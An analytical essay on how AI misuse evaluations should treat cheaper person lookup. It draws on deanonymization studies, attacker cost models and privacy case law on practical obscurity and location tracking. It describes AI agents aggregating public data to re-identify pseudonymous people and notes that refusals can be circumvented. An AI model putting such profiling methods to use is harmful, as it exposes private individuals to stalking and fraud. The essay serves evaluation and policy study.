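# When cheaper lookup counts as a new capability in AI misuse evaluations

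## What misuse evaluations measure and where search costs come in

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could help someone deliberately cause serious harm. AI companies and government bodies both run these tests, which developed around weapons and hacking. In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute listed chemical, biological and cyber misuse as priorities because the harms there could be particularly large, but it did not list the use of AI to look people up.

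Looking people up has become very cheap. An AI agent is a language model that runs searches and other tools by itself over many steps. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one that assembles a detailed profile from public information, starting with little more than a person's name and affiliation. Each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3, and over 90% of the facts were right. It is hard to tell from the usual tests whether this fall in price is a dangerous capability in its own right, because of what those tests measure.

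### Capability, safeguards and uplift

"Capability" in this field means potential. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, states that realised harm also depends on where a system runs, what its user intends and what filters are applied to its output. A high score therefore does not predict how much harm will follow.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main methods of testing AI models for weapons and cyber misuse. In automated tests, the model answers a fixed set of questions. Virologists wrote one such set, with 322 questions, to test practical knowledge of virology lab work. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model. In human uplift trials, testers give the AI to one group of people but not to a similar group, then compare how well the two groups perform.

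A safeguard test checks whether a deployed system refuses, limits or detects misuse, regardless of what the underlying model can do. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes between safeguards that stop people using the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it and safeguards that stop people who would misuse the system from accessing it at all. A model might be excellent at finding a stranger's home address but refuse every request to do so. It would pass the safeguard test but still have the dangerous capability, which anyone who got around the refusals could use.

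It is easy to confuse what a model cannot do with what it declines to do. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on interview transcripts from 33 scientists whose names the publisher had removed. The agent named 11 of them. The paper groups the other 22 together as "refusals or abstentions", so readers cannot tell how many the agent was unable to identify and how many it declined to look for.

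Uplift is the difference an AI system makes to what a person can achieve. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is how well people perform with the AI and H is how well they perform without it. A ratio of 1 means that the AI added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. People working without the AI can still use search engines, documentation and other ordinary tools.

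Those people, with their tools and their time budget, make up the comparison arm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) shows how much detail the arm needs. Novices came to a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Everyone had the internet, and half also had language models and training in their use. In the internet-only arm, firewalls blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read discussion forums but could not post on them or email anyone for help. Changing any of these rules may change the measured uplift.

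Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance that comes from AI access, that the British institute reserves it for bad actors and harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next. For lookup, the useful sense is the one about human performance, which compares what a person can do with AI access to what they could do before.

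### Three ways a system can add to harm

Biological and chemical evaluations mostly test whether an AI system can supply knowledge that its user could not otherwise get. Vaccaro and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a novice who could not carry out a task at all can do so with the system's help. H is then zero and the ratio goes to infinity, which they treat as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny.

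A system can also infer something from data the user already holds. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer each user's age, sex, location, income and other attributes. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn" without naming the city, and GPT-4 inferred Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. Across the whole set, the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

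A system can also make accessible information easier to find and combine. None of the information is secret and no single step takes much insight, but somebody has to collect facts from different places, discard those about other people with the same name and put the rest together. Combining pieces of information so that they reveal more together than separately is called aggregation. When the result links an anonymised record or a pseudonymous account to a particular person, it is called re-identification. Chen and colleagues give an example of both. A student posts an acceptance email from a conference with the name blacked out and mentions that this is a first paper. A second post reveals roughly where the campus is. The conference publishes its list of accepted papers with authors and universities. Combining the posts with this list identifies the person behind the account, which neither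 source does alone.

Investigators call this kind of work open-source intelligence (OSINT), which means finding and analysing information that is publicly accessible or on general sale. *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, refers to "publicly or commercially available information", so a file that a data broker sells to any customer counts as much as a free web page. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI in this field and concluded that investigators lack the capacity to process, check and combine information, not access to it. AI agents provide that capacity cheaply.

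These cases overlap. An agent that infers "Melbourne" from a hook turn will use it to narrow a search. Human labellers could also make most of the inferences in Staab and colleagues' study, but at about 100 times the cost and 240 times the time, so the AI's advantage there was partly a saving of time and money. The cases differ in what the user would have lacked without the AI: knowledge, insight, or only time and money. Cheaper lookup, the subject here, is the case where the user lacked only time and money.

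### Why cheap lookup tends to score zero

The standard definitions seem to support the objection that whatever an AI looks up was already on the internet. One developer's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". If that wording were applied literally to personal information, an agent that works from public pages would add nothing. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, argued similarly about Staab and colleagues' experiment. It said that because people had done the same task, the risk was not unique to language models, which merely "expedited" it.

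A skilled person could often find the same information as a model. Lermen and colleagues, whose agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile, write that a skilled investigator would also recognise the clues it used, and that language models change matters by reducing cost, not necessarily by exceeding human ability. The uplift can still be greater than zero, depending on what the evaluator chose to count.

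Suppose an investigator identifies nine out of ten people, spending five hours on each. With an agent, the investigator still identifies nine out of ten but spends ten minutes on each. U is exactly 1 if performance is measured by the share of people identified, and 30 if it is measured by people identified per hour. Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio can use either measure (they mention items processed per minute as a possible one), so an evaluator can report "no uplift" or "thirtyfold uplift" from the same results.

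For a weapon that could kill thousands, it is defensible to count successes and ignore hours, because a single success would be catastrophic and a determined group may well put in the time. Stalking, fraud and exposure harm one person at a time, so the number of people an attacker can target is a large part of the harm. The legal term for the protection that information has because it is laborious to compile is "practical obscurity". OpenAI already takes some account of cost by asking whether an outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could have achieved it without frontier AI, including at that scale, by that actor or for that cost.

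### When a lookup pays

A small model shows why price can matter so much. Call the money, time and skill needed to find and join accessible information the lookup cost, c. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and G the gain from a success. An attempt pays when

p × G > c.

Suppose a fraud brings in $20 when it works, and it works on one target in ten. An attempt earns $2 on average, so a lookup is worth at most $2. If finding out enough about each target costs $100, nobody tries. If it costs $1, the average profit is $1 per target, and it makes sense for the fraudster to go through the whole list.

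The inequality is a simplified form of one in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article on the economics of online crime, which calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". That article also explains why cost limited personal attacks. Sending one scam email to a million people costs little more than sending it to a thousand, but anything that needs knowledge of the individual target costs roughly a thousand times as much for a thousand people as for one. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of dogs' names. The name of someone's dog may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the dogs' names of a million users would cost far more than the names are worth.

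Lowering c relaxes the condition in two directions, which the break-even points make visible.

| Lookup cost | Gain needed to break even, at one success in ten | Success rate needed to break even, for a $20 gain |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,000 | None: even certain success loses $80 |
| $10 | $100 | One in two |
| $1 | $10 | One in twenty |

The middle column shows which targets are worth looking up. A $100 lookup makes sense only if the attacker can take at least $1,000 from the target, while a $1 lookup makes sense for almost anybody. The right-hand column shows which attackers can profit. One who succeeds once in fifteen tries can't make a profit at $10 a lookup but can make a modest one at $1. Skill affects the lookup cost, c, as well as the success rate. A professional who knew which records to search always had a lower c than a beginner, and an agent that does the searching removes much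 of that difference.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted both effects. Its main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker researches a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. The research and writing took skilled labour. The report argued that automating them would let more people carry out these attacks, perhaps without speaking the victim's language, and let attackers be less selective about victims. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) write that attackers previously had to choose between depth and breadth, either studying one valuable target closely or attacking millions of people crudely. They expect language models to allow both at once. They think this holds even if the models are unreliable, because an attacker who loses a tenth of the attempts to model mistakes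 loses about a tenth of the value.

The model leaves out at least two things that can change the answer. First, lookup is seldom the only cost. If the fraudster must also spend $5 per target on writing messages and moving money, a fall in c from $100 to $1 changes nothing, because the total of $6 is still more than $2. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that these later expenses must be counted, and that turning access into cash is usually the hard part. An evaluator who finds that lookup has become a hundred times cheaper still has to ask whether lookup was what held people back. Second, some attackers, such as stalkers or vengeful former partners, are not after money, and nobody can put a number on their G. For them, the inequality shows only that a lower cost may add attempts and will not remove any.

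### Scoring a search

The chance of success, p, depends on how often an agent finds the right person, and evaluators need more than one number to describe that. Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 anonymous accounts and a list of 1,000 named people, and knows that 80 of the accounts belong to people on the list. The 1,000 people are the candidate pool, the set the agent searches for a match. The base rate is the share of queries (here, accounts) with a correct match in the pool, which is 80%.

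The agent names the owners of 50 accounts, 40 of them correctly, and declines to guess at the other 50. Precision is the share of the returned names that are correct, which is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Recall is the share of the people who could be found whom the agent identifies correctly, which is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The other 20 of the 100 accounts do not count against recall, because no agent could have matched them to the list. An agent that gives a name only when the evidence is strong will usually have high precision and low recall, while one that guesses on weak evidence will usually have the reverse.

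A larger pool of candidates makes matching accounts harder, though perhaps less than one would guess. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the forum Hacker News at 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000.

A lower base rate reduces precision. Suppose only 8 of the 100 accounts belong to somebody on the list, and the agent still identifies half of them and still returns ten wrong names. Recall stays at 50%, but the agent now correctly exposes four people and falsely accuses ten, so precision drops from 80% to 29%. In most of Lermen and colleagues' experiments, every account had a true match in the pool, which they describe as the best case for the attacker. Someone searching the open web for an anonymous critic can't be sure a match exists.

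## Why a collection of public records can be private

Before measuring precision, recall and price, an evaluator has to decide whether making public information easier to find harms anyone. If it doesn't, those measures only describe how good a search tool is. In two leading cases on versions of this question, courts in America and Europe held that gathering facts about a person into one place can intrude on privacy even when each fact was already lawfully public.

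### The FBI rap sheet

The American case began when a CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. Pennsylvania's crime commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI held "rap sheets" on over 24 million people, which listed their arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. It refused the request, then released the records of three of the Medicos after they died. The U.S. Supreme Court case, *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), was about the records of the fourth, Charles Medico.

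The journalists wanted Medico's rap sheet only "insofar as it contained matters of public record". Courts usually record arrests, indictments, convictions and sentences in files that anyone can read, so a person willing to visit enough courthouses might have found the same events. The Department of Justice told the journalists it had no record of financial crimes by Medico, but would not say whether it had a record of any other crimes.

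Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, but Exemption 7(C) lets the agency withhold law enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to constitute an unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". The appeals court thought that Medico had little privacy left to invade, because the events were on the public record. Judge Starr dissented, warning that this approach would turn the government into a clearinghouse that released personal records on anyone, to anyone, for any purpose.

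The Supreme Court sided with the government. The journalists had argued that Medico's interest in keeping a compilation of public events private was close to zero, which the Court called a "cramped notion of personal privacy". It reasoned that nearly every fact about a person is known to somebody, so privacy must include some control over how widely a fact spreads. It also inferred that the contents of the rap sheets were not freely available, because otherwise the government would not have needed to spend money preparing, indexing and maintaining them, and the journalists would not have needed FOIA to get them. The Court thought that compiling hard-to-obtain information plainly changes the privacy interest. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary held in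 one place. Such a summary would destroy what the government called "practical obscurity".

The Court found support for this view in existing practice. All but three states restricted public access to criminal-history summaries, even though the individual events were public. Congress had let only banks, licensing officials and a few others see rap sheets. The Court also relied on an earlier case about disciplinary summaries that the Air Force Academy had posted on 40 squadron noticeboards, usually with the names removed. In that case, it had accepted that releasing the summaries years later could still hurt a former cadet, because colleagues might never have identified him or might have forgotten the episode. It reasoned that an ordinary citizen has a similar privacy interest in old offences that people have forgotten. The FBI normally kept a rap sheet until its subject turned 80, long after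 most people would have forgotten the offences.

The Court still had to decide whether the invasion of privacy was "unwarranted". It held that who was asking and why could not affect the answer, so the journalists had the same rights as a curious neighbour or a prospective employer. The test was whether the document would show citizens "what their government is up to", which the Court took to be FOIA's central purpose. Any criminal history Medico had would not directly show how the congressman had behaved or how the Defense Department awarded contracts. The Court accepted that the public had some interest in it, but not the kind that FOIA was meant to serve.

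The Court then made a general rule that releasing law enforcement records about a private citizen is an unwarranted invasion of privacy when the request seeks no official information about an agency's own work. Under this rule, judges need not weigh the facts of each case. Justices Blackmun and Brennan agreed that any rap sheet on Medico should stay closed but rejected the rule. They gave the counterexample of a candidate for Congress whose rap sheet showed a conviction for tax fraud five years earlier.

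### When a search engine does the compiling

The FBI compiled and stored its rap sheets in advance, whereas a search engine assembles its page about a person only when somebody types in the name. An AI agent works more like the search engine.

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* published two announcements of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Twelve years later, people who searched Google for his name still got links to those pages. He complained to Spain's data protection agency about both the newspaper and Google. The agency rejected the complaint against the newspaper, because the labour ministry had ordered the announcements to attract bidders, but upheld the one against Google. The case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which decided it as *Google Spain* (2014).

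The CJEU held that a search engine's use of personal data is separate from the publisher's and has an additional effect on the person. It rejected Google's argument that anyone who wanted information removed should ask the publisher, who had put it online and could take it down. The court said that searching for someone's name gives a "structured overview" of the information about them on the internet, which people could otherwise have connected only with great difficulty, if at all. It concluded that including a page in the results for someone's name can interfere with their privacy more than the page itself does.

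The court held that Google might have to remove the links from the results for Costeja González's name, even though the newspaper's pages were lawful and stayed online. He did not have to show that the links had harmed him. The court said that a person's rights would usually outweigh both Google's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information through a name search, unless the public had a particularly strong interest, for example because of the person's role in public life. Here the information was sensitive and 16 years old, and the court saw no sign of such an interest, but it left that for the Spanish court to check.

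The two rulings rest on different laws. One lets a government agency withhold a file, while the other makes a private company change its search results. In both, the judges compared the compiled information with the work someone would otherwise have had to do to compile it.

### Why difficulty protects people

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), by the legal scholar Harry Surden, gives a general account of how the effort of finding records can protect privacy. Societies restrain behaviour with laws, social norms, prices and physical or technical barriers. Some barriers, such as fences, are deliberate. Others are by-products of the technology of the day, and Surden calls these "latent structural constraints". His main example is paper court files. A single case could produce thousands of pages, some containing social security numbers or financial details. To find them, someone had to go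 to the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through them. The law did not need to forbid this, because the labour involved kept it from happening often. That labour was no longer needed once searchable files were available on public websites.

Surden points out that policymakers easily overlook this kind of protection because no statute sets it out. He therefore warns against taking the lack of a law as evidence that society chose to leave the information unprotected. Lawmakers may never have had to think about protecting it.

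A law passed afterwards may be a weaker substitute. High search costs stop most people before they start, whereas a law deters them only through the punishment they expect, which Surden describes as the chance of detection and conviction multiplied by the penalty. This adds a term to the break-even condition for a lookup. If q is the chance of punishment and S is what the punishment costs the offender, an attempt pays when

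p × G > c + q × S.

Suppose the lookup cost, c, falls from $100 to $1, and one attempt in a thousand leads to punishment. To deter the same attempts as before, the expected penalty, q × S, would have to be $99, so each punishment would have to cost the offender $99,000.

Surden treats whether a particular search violates privacy as a question of policy. He does not claim that every obstacle to searching is worth keeping, since obstacles also block harmless or useful searches. He advises looking at what a new technology has made easier and asking whether that behaviour now deserves its own rule. An evaluator has to make a similar judgement, because easier lookup alone does not show that anyone is worse off.

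Information can be hard to use for reasons other than the cost of looking it up. *The Case for Online Obscurity* (Hartzog and Stutzman, 2013) defines information as obscure online if it lacks at least one of four things people need to find or understand it: search visibility (a search will turn it up), unprotected access (it is open without a password or similar control), identification (it reveals whom it is about) and clarity (an outsider can make sense of it).

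An AI agent can supply three of the four without breaking into anything. It supplies identification when it combines a student's posts with a conference's list of accepted papers, and clarity when it works out that a "hook turn" means Melbourne. It can also collect pages from many separate sites that an ordinary search for the name would miss. A password still keeps the agent out, unless it finds the same information elsewhere. An evaluation that checks only whether an agent can find pages containing a person's name tests only one of these abilities.

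Daniel Solove's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) treats aggregation as a privacy problem separate from the disclosure of any single fact. People reveal things in different places with some expectation of what others will be able to learn from them. Combining the pieces defeats that expectation and gives whoever holds the result more power over the person. Facts taken from different settings may also give a distorted picture when combined. The rap sheets could mislead in a simpler way, because, as the Supreme Court noted, they were sometimes wrong or incomplete and sometimes contained information about other people with similar names.

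Helen Nissenbaum places less emphasis on how hard information is to find. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that every social setting has norms about what information is appropriate there and who may receive it. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. Sharing information in a way that breaks the norms of the setting it came from violates privacy, even if the information was never secret.

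Obscurity and contextual integrity can give different answers about the same lookup. Suppose an agent finds a woman's new address from a planning application and a photograph of her street. This reduces her obscurity by the same amount whether the user is a former partner she has fled or a solicitor trying to tell her about an inheritance. Under Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, the two cases differ because of who receives the address and on what terms. Obscurity is therefore more useful for measuring what an agent can do, and contextual integrity is more useful for deciding which uses count as misuse.

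### Objections from the press

The simplest objection to calling a collection of public records private is that anyone may already read each record, so it is hard to see what a person loses when somebody reads two of them together. American law on publication gives this objection some support. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish the publication of a rape victim's name taken from public records.

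In its *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (1988), the government agreed that people with criminal records had no right to stop the spread of that information, and that the press could publish whatever it obtained. But it argued that a person can have a real interest in privacy without an enforceable right to it. That interest may be too weak to justify restricting free speech but still strong enough to justify refusing a request for a government file.

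A second reply is that obscurity can protect people without being perfect. According to an essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2013), competent and determined searchers can always find a way to get information, but the effort deters less committed ones. The center has also defended a California law that lets minors delete their own posts but not copies that other people have made. Critics said the law could not erase a post that had gone viral, and the center replied that the law still made such posts harder to find.

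I would be too quick to say that this settles the matter, because it rests on a claim about behaviour.

Neither judgment contains figures on how many people used to make such searches or how many gave up because of the effort. The replies show that a compilation can matter to the person it describes, but not how many people the difficulty of searching used to protect, or from whom.

Press-freedom advocates also object that the doctrine shields the government. *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009), an article in the Reporters Committee's magazine *The News Media & The Law*, disputes the idea that arrest records reveal nothing about what the government is doing. It argues that arrests that never lead to prosecution show how officials decide which cases to drop, and that arrests without convictions may show what kinds of people end up behind bars. The article adds that anyone requesting records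 that name a living person must show that the documents will reveal something about the government, which is hard to do without the documents. The Associated Press ran into this problem when it sought John Walker Lindh's clemency petition. The government cited Lindh's privacy, and the AP lost in court.

Redaction partly answers this objection. Someone studying dropped prosecutions usually needs many records but not the names in them, and FOIA allows agencies to release documents with identifying details removed. But redaction does not help a reporter investigating one contractor, and it does not always hide who somebody is. Blackmun and Brennan's approach handles the reporter's case better because it would have allowed exceptions. The objection is a strong argument against the Court's general rule and its narrow view of the public interest, but a much weaker argument that compiling records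 has no effect on privacy.

The reasoning can also become circular. The Supreme Court took the journalists' need to use FOIA as partial evidence that the rap sheets were hard to obtain. By that reasoning, any record requested through FOIA could count as obscure. *The News Media & The Law* gives the example of *Isley v. Executive Office for the U.S. Attorneys*, in which a man asked for documents that he had already received through FOIA years before. The appeals court refused, presuming that the documents were no longer freely available because he was using FOIA to get them. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by measuring how hard the information is to find.

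Another complaint is that the doctrine leaves records open to anyone with the time and money to travel between courthouses but denies everyone else a convenient way to see them. That may stop a local reporter or a tenant checking on a landlord, but not a determined stalker. Utah's Judicial Council faced this problem in 2004, when it was deciding whether to put court records online. It defended the "very real benefits" of practical obscurity but conceded that the idea might prove "quaint" and "Luddite", and it ultimately recommended online access.

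Surden would replace the crude barrier with a more precise one, since a law can prohibit harmful searches and allow useful ones. *Google Spain* comes closer to this than the American rule does, because it leaves the original page online and makes an exception for people in public life. Others would deliberately keep some of the inefficiency. Hartzog and Selinger (2015), in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, recommend making government surveillance harder through measures such as warrants and strong encryption. Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued at a conference marking the decision's twentieth anniversary that "we do have privacy because we have practical obscurity."

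### What carries over to AI evaluation

Like the judges, evaluators can ask what somebody would really have had to do to assemble the information, not just whether it was possible. An evaluator who gives an agent's profile a score of zero because every fact in it appears on some web page repeats the argument that the Supreme Court rejected. The evaluator should also score the profile as a whole, since marking each fact right or wrong misses what the facts reveal together.

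Both courts were concerned with private individuals, and the CJEU expected the balance to change for people in public life. Neither court would have worried much about an agent that assembles a biography of a senator, so a test that used only well-known people would measure little of the harm at issue.

*On the Right to Obscurity* (Hartzog and Selinger, 2026) treats obscurity as relative to the searcher, protecting a person when certain others would struggle to find the information or understand it properly. The same address can be hard for an angry stranger to find but easy for a private detective. An evaluator therefore has to specify for whom the agent makes the search easier.

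The comparison also needs a fixed date, because obscure information can become easier to find. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act Guide* (2004) advised agencies that people generally have no expectation of privacy in information that is widely available, but may have one in information that was once public and has become hard to obtain. If AI agents make nearly everything easy to find, a lawyer could argue that little obscurity remains to protect. An evaluator who reasoned the same way, using a world already full of such agents as the baseline, would find that the agents had done no harm.

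Other parts of the doctrine do not carry over. *Reporters Committee* is about what a government agency must disclose, which the Supreme Court explicitly distinguished from whether someone could sue for invasion of privacy or had a constitutional right to privacy. The decision would not have stopped the CBS correspondent from going to each courthouse and compiling the records on Medico by hand, and it does not stop data brokers from selling their own compilations. *Google Spain* applies to a private company, but it sets duties for the operator of a search engine, not for the person searching for a name. Neither case decides whether someone who uses an AI agent to look up a stranger has done anything wrong.

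The Supreme Court refused to consider who was asking or why, because FOIA gives everybody the same rights. Misuse evaluators are concerned with people who intend harm, so they have to specify who those people are and what they want the information for. They also have to consider legitimate users who benefit from easier lookup, such as journalists, creditors and people tracing lost relatives. The Court largely set aside these users' interests because they fell outside FOIA's purpose.

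Neither court said how much easier access must become before it counts as an intrusion. The judges didn't need to set a threshold, because the rap sheet and the search results were both so much easier to use than the scattered originals. American courts have had to consider falling costs more closely in cases on police tracking, including *Jones*, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

The rulings also provide little guidance on how serious the harm is. Exemption 7(C) requires only that disclosure could reasonably be expected to invade privacy without justification, and Costeja González did not have to prove that the search results had hurt him. A dangerous-capability evaluation has to meet a higher standard because it is meant to detect serious harm. A profile that brings up an old debt and one that leads a violent man to his former wife's new home may both invade privacy, and an agent might produce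 either for the same few dollars.

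## How large a fall in cost should count

American judges have come closest to setting a threshold in Fourth Amendment cases about police tracking. The amendment bars unreasonable government searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), police action has counted as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, and a search usually requires a warrant. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no such expectation, because anyone can see the car. Police still needed officers to follow a car at that time.

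### Practical protection in *Jones*

In the Supreme Court case *US v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS device to the Jeep of Antoine Jones, whom they suspected of leading a cocaine conspiracy, and recorded the Jeep's movements for four weeks. All nine justices ruled for Jones, but the majority relied on the fact that police had attached the device to his property. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, thought the attachment was trivial and the tracking was important.

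Surden's argument about structural protection also applies to the police. Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense. GPS made such surveillance "relatively easy and cheap".

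People never expected anyone to log all their journeys because it would have cost too much, but Alito based his limit on how long the tracking lasted. Short-term tracking on public streets was acceptable, while longer tracking counted as a search in investigations of most offences. He declined to say when tracking became a search, only that police had "surely" passed that point before four weeks. He gave no cost figures for either method.

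Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, giving that view five votes. She gave more weight to what the data reveal, such as visits to a psychiatrist, a mosque or a defence lawyer. She added that because GPS is cheap and secret, it escapes two ordinary checks on the police, "limited police resources and community hostility".

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, criticized Alito's line. He argued that the Court had never treated watching a public street as a search, however many agents did it. He asked why four weeks was too long, and how a judge should treat two days of tracking a seller of stolen electronics or six months of tracking a suspected terrorist. Alito had left open whether long tracking would be a search in cases of "extraordinary offenses", where police might have done it with older methods. Scalia replied that no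 precedent made the answer depend on the crime.

### A price list for surveillance

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, started from the legal scholar Orin Kerr's theory of equilibrium adjustment. It holds that judges strengthen Fourth Amendment protections when technology gives the police more power and weaken them when technology helps criminals, so that the balance stays roughly where it was. Paul Ohm had asked for statistics to show how far the balance had moved, and suggested that solving a crime should take as long on average as it used to. Bankston and Soltani supplied figures, but they measured the cost of surveillance in money rather than the time taken to solve a crime.

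The estimates start with an FBI agent, who costs about $131,000 a year and works 2,600 hours, or $50 an hour. One agent on foot is easy to spot and to lose, so secret pursuit takes five, at $250 an hour. A car adds about $5 an hour. A beeper is a radio transmitter hidden on the target's car or among the goods it carries, and two agents have to drive close enough to pick up its signal. With GPS, two agents spend an hour fitting the device and another hour removing it, which costs $200. A $40 monthly subscription brings the total to $240, whether the tracking lasts a day or four weeks. Phone companies charged the police for locating a customer's phone, and the figures below use their 2009 rates.

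| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car, two agents | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| Five cars, one agent each | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone, T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
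| Phone, AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone, Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The figures are for continuous, secret tracking by federal agents in a city and its suburbs. They include only the cost that one more investigation adds, so they leave out the price of the cars and devices. They also leave out the cost of reviewing the data afterwards, which can matter in short cases. Over one day, a beeper costs about 11 times as much as GPS. If an analyst then spent four hours interpreting the GPS log, at the same $50 an hour, the ratio would fall to about 6. Over 28 days, the beeper would still cost more than 30 times as much as GPS, even with 40 hours of analysis added to the GPS cost.

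Bankston and Soltani derive a rule of thumb from these costs. If a new technique makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. The beeper cut the cost of a five-car pursuit by a factor of about 2.6, which fits the Court's finding in *Knotts* that following a beeper on public roads was not a search. GPS tracking over 28 days was nearly 300 times cheaper than a beeper and about 770 times cheaper than five cars, which fits *Jones*. A technique does not trigger the rule just by being new. For example, a "Stingray", a device that imitates a phone mast, costs as much to run as a beeper because two agents still have to drive it around.

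Bankston and Soltani welcome police efficiency and argue that only a radical increase in police power calls for new legal limits. This is their answer to the objection that the rule punishes the police for being efficient. They offer cost as one measure among others and invite better estimates.

### From seven days to two hours

The Supreme Court has never adopted the tenfold rule, but it has kept returning to Alito's point about cost, adding different considerations to it over time.

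In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained records of the antennas a robbery suspect's phone connected to, which gave 12,898 location points over 127 days. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a Fourth Amendment search, and did not decide whether a shorter period would be. It quoted Justice Alito's remark that following a suspect for a long time had been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", and said police could now reconstruct someone's movements at the click of a button.

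Cost alone could not have decided *Carpenter*. Under the "third-party doctrine", people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company, and the Court had already applied this to bank records and dialled phone numbers, which were also easy to obtain. The Court distinguished phone location records because they reveal far more, including visits to homes and doctors' offices, and because nobody really chooses to share them. The records also let police trace a person's movements over the previous month, which no team of agents could have done after the fact at any price.

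In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court removed the time limit. A man had robbed a Virginia credit union, and police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, then the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The Court held by 6–3 that obtaining his location data was a search, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant made it lawful.

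Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion relies heavily on how revealing the data are. Google's Location History placed a phone within about 20 metres and recorded its position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*. It could also estimate which floor of a building someone was on. Because users consulted it as a kind of diary, Kagan treated it as more their own than a phone company's antenna records. She separately considered ease, since police could reconstruct anybody's movements "with no real effort" and without choosing a suspect or place in advance, but she gave no prices and set no cost ratio.

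The amount of data no longer determined what counted as a search, as it had in *Jones* and *Carpenter*. The government argued that two hours of data reveal too little to count. Kagan answered that two hours can expose a visit to an abortion clinic or a political rally, and that the Fourth Amendment's protection has never depended on whether an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In her view, the government's power to look is no smaller when it selects only two hours from a database that covers everyone.

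Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He asked why two hours of digital tracking should invade privacy when an officer could lawfully tail Chatrie for two hours. To tail him, officers would have had to know whom to follow before the robbery, but Location History let them pick him out afterwards from everyone who had been nearby. That difference better explains the ruling. Price can't explain it, because at Bankston and Soltani's rates, five agents on foot could have followed him for two hours for $500.

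Alito, whose opinion in *Jones* had started this line of reasoning, dissented. He listed "costliness" among nine features of a technology that the Court had considered in earlier cases, along with intrusiveness and accuracy. In his view, Chatrie had a much weaker claim than Carpenter, because the data covered two hours, the geofence centred on a public place and Chatrie had opted in to Location History. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of the dissent. Alito alone also charged that all that now matters is whether police can easily get location data with technology that did not exist in "an earlier age".

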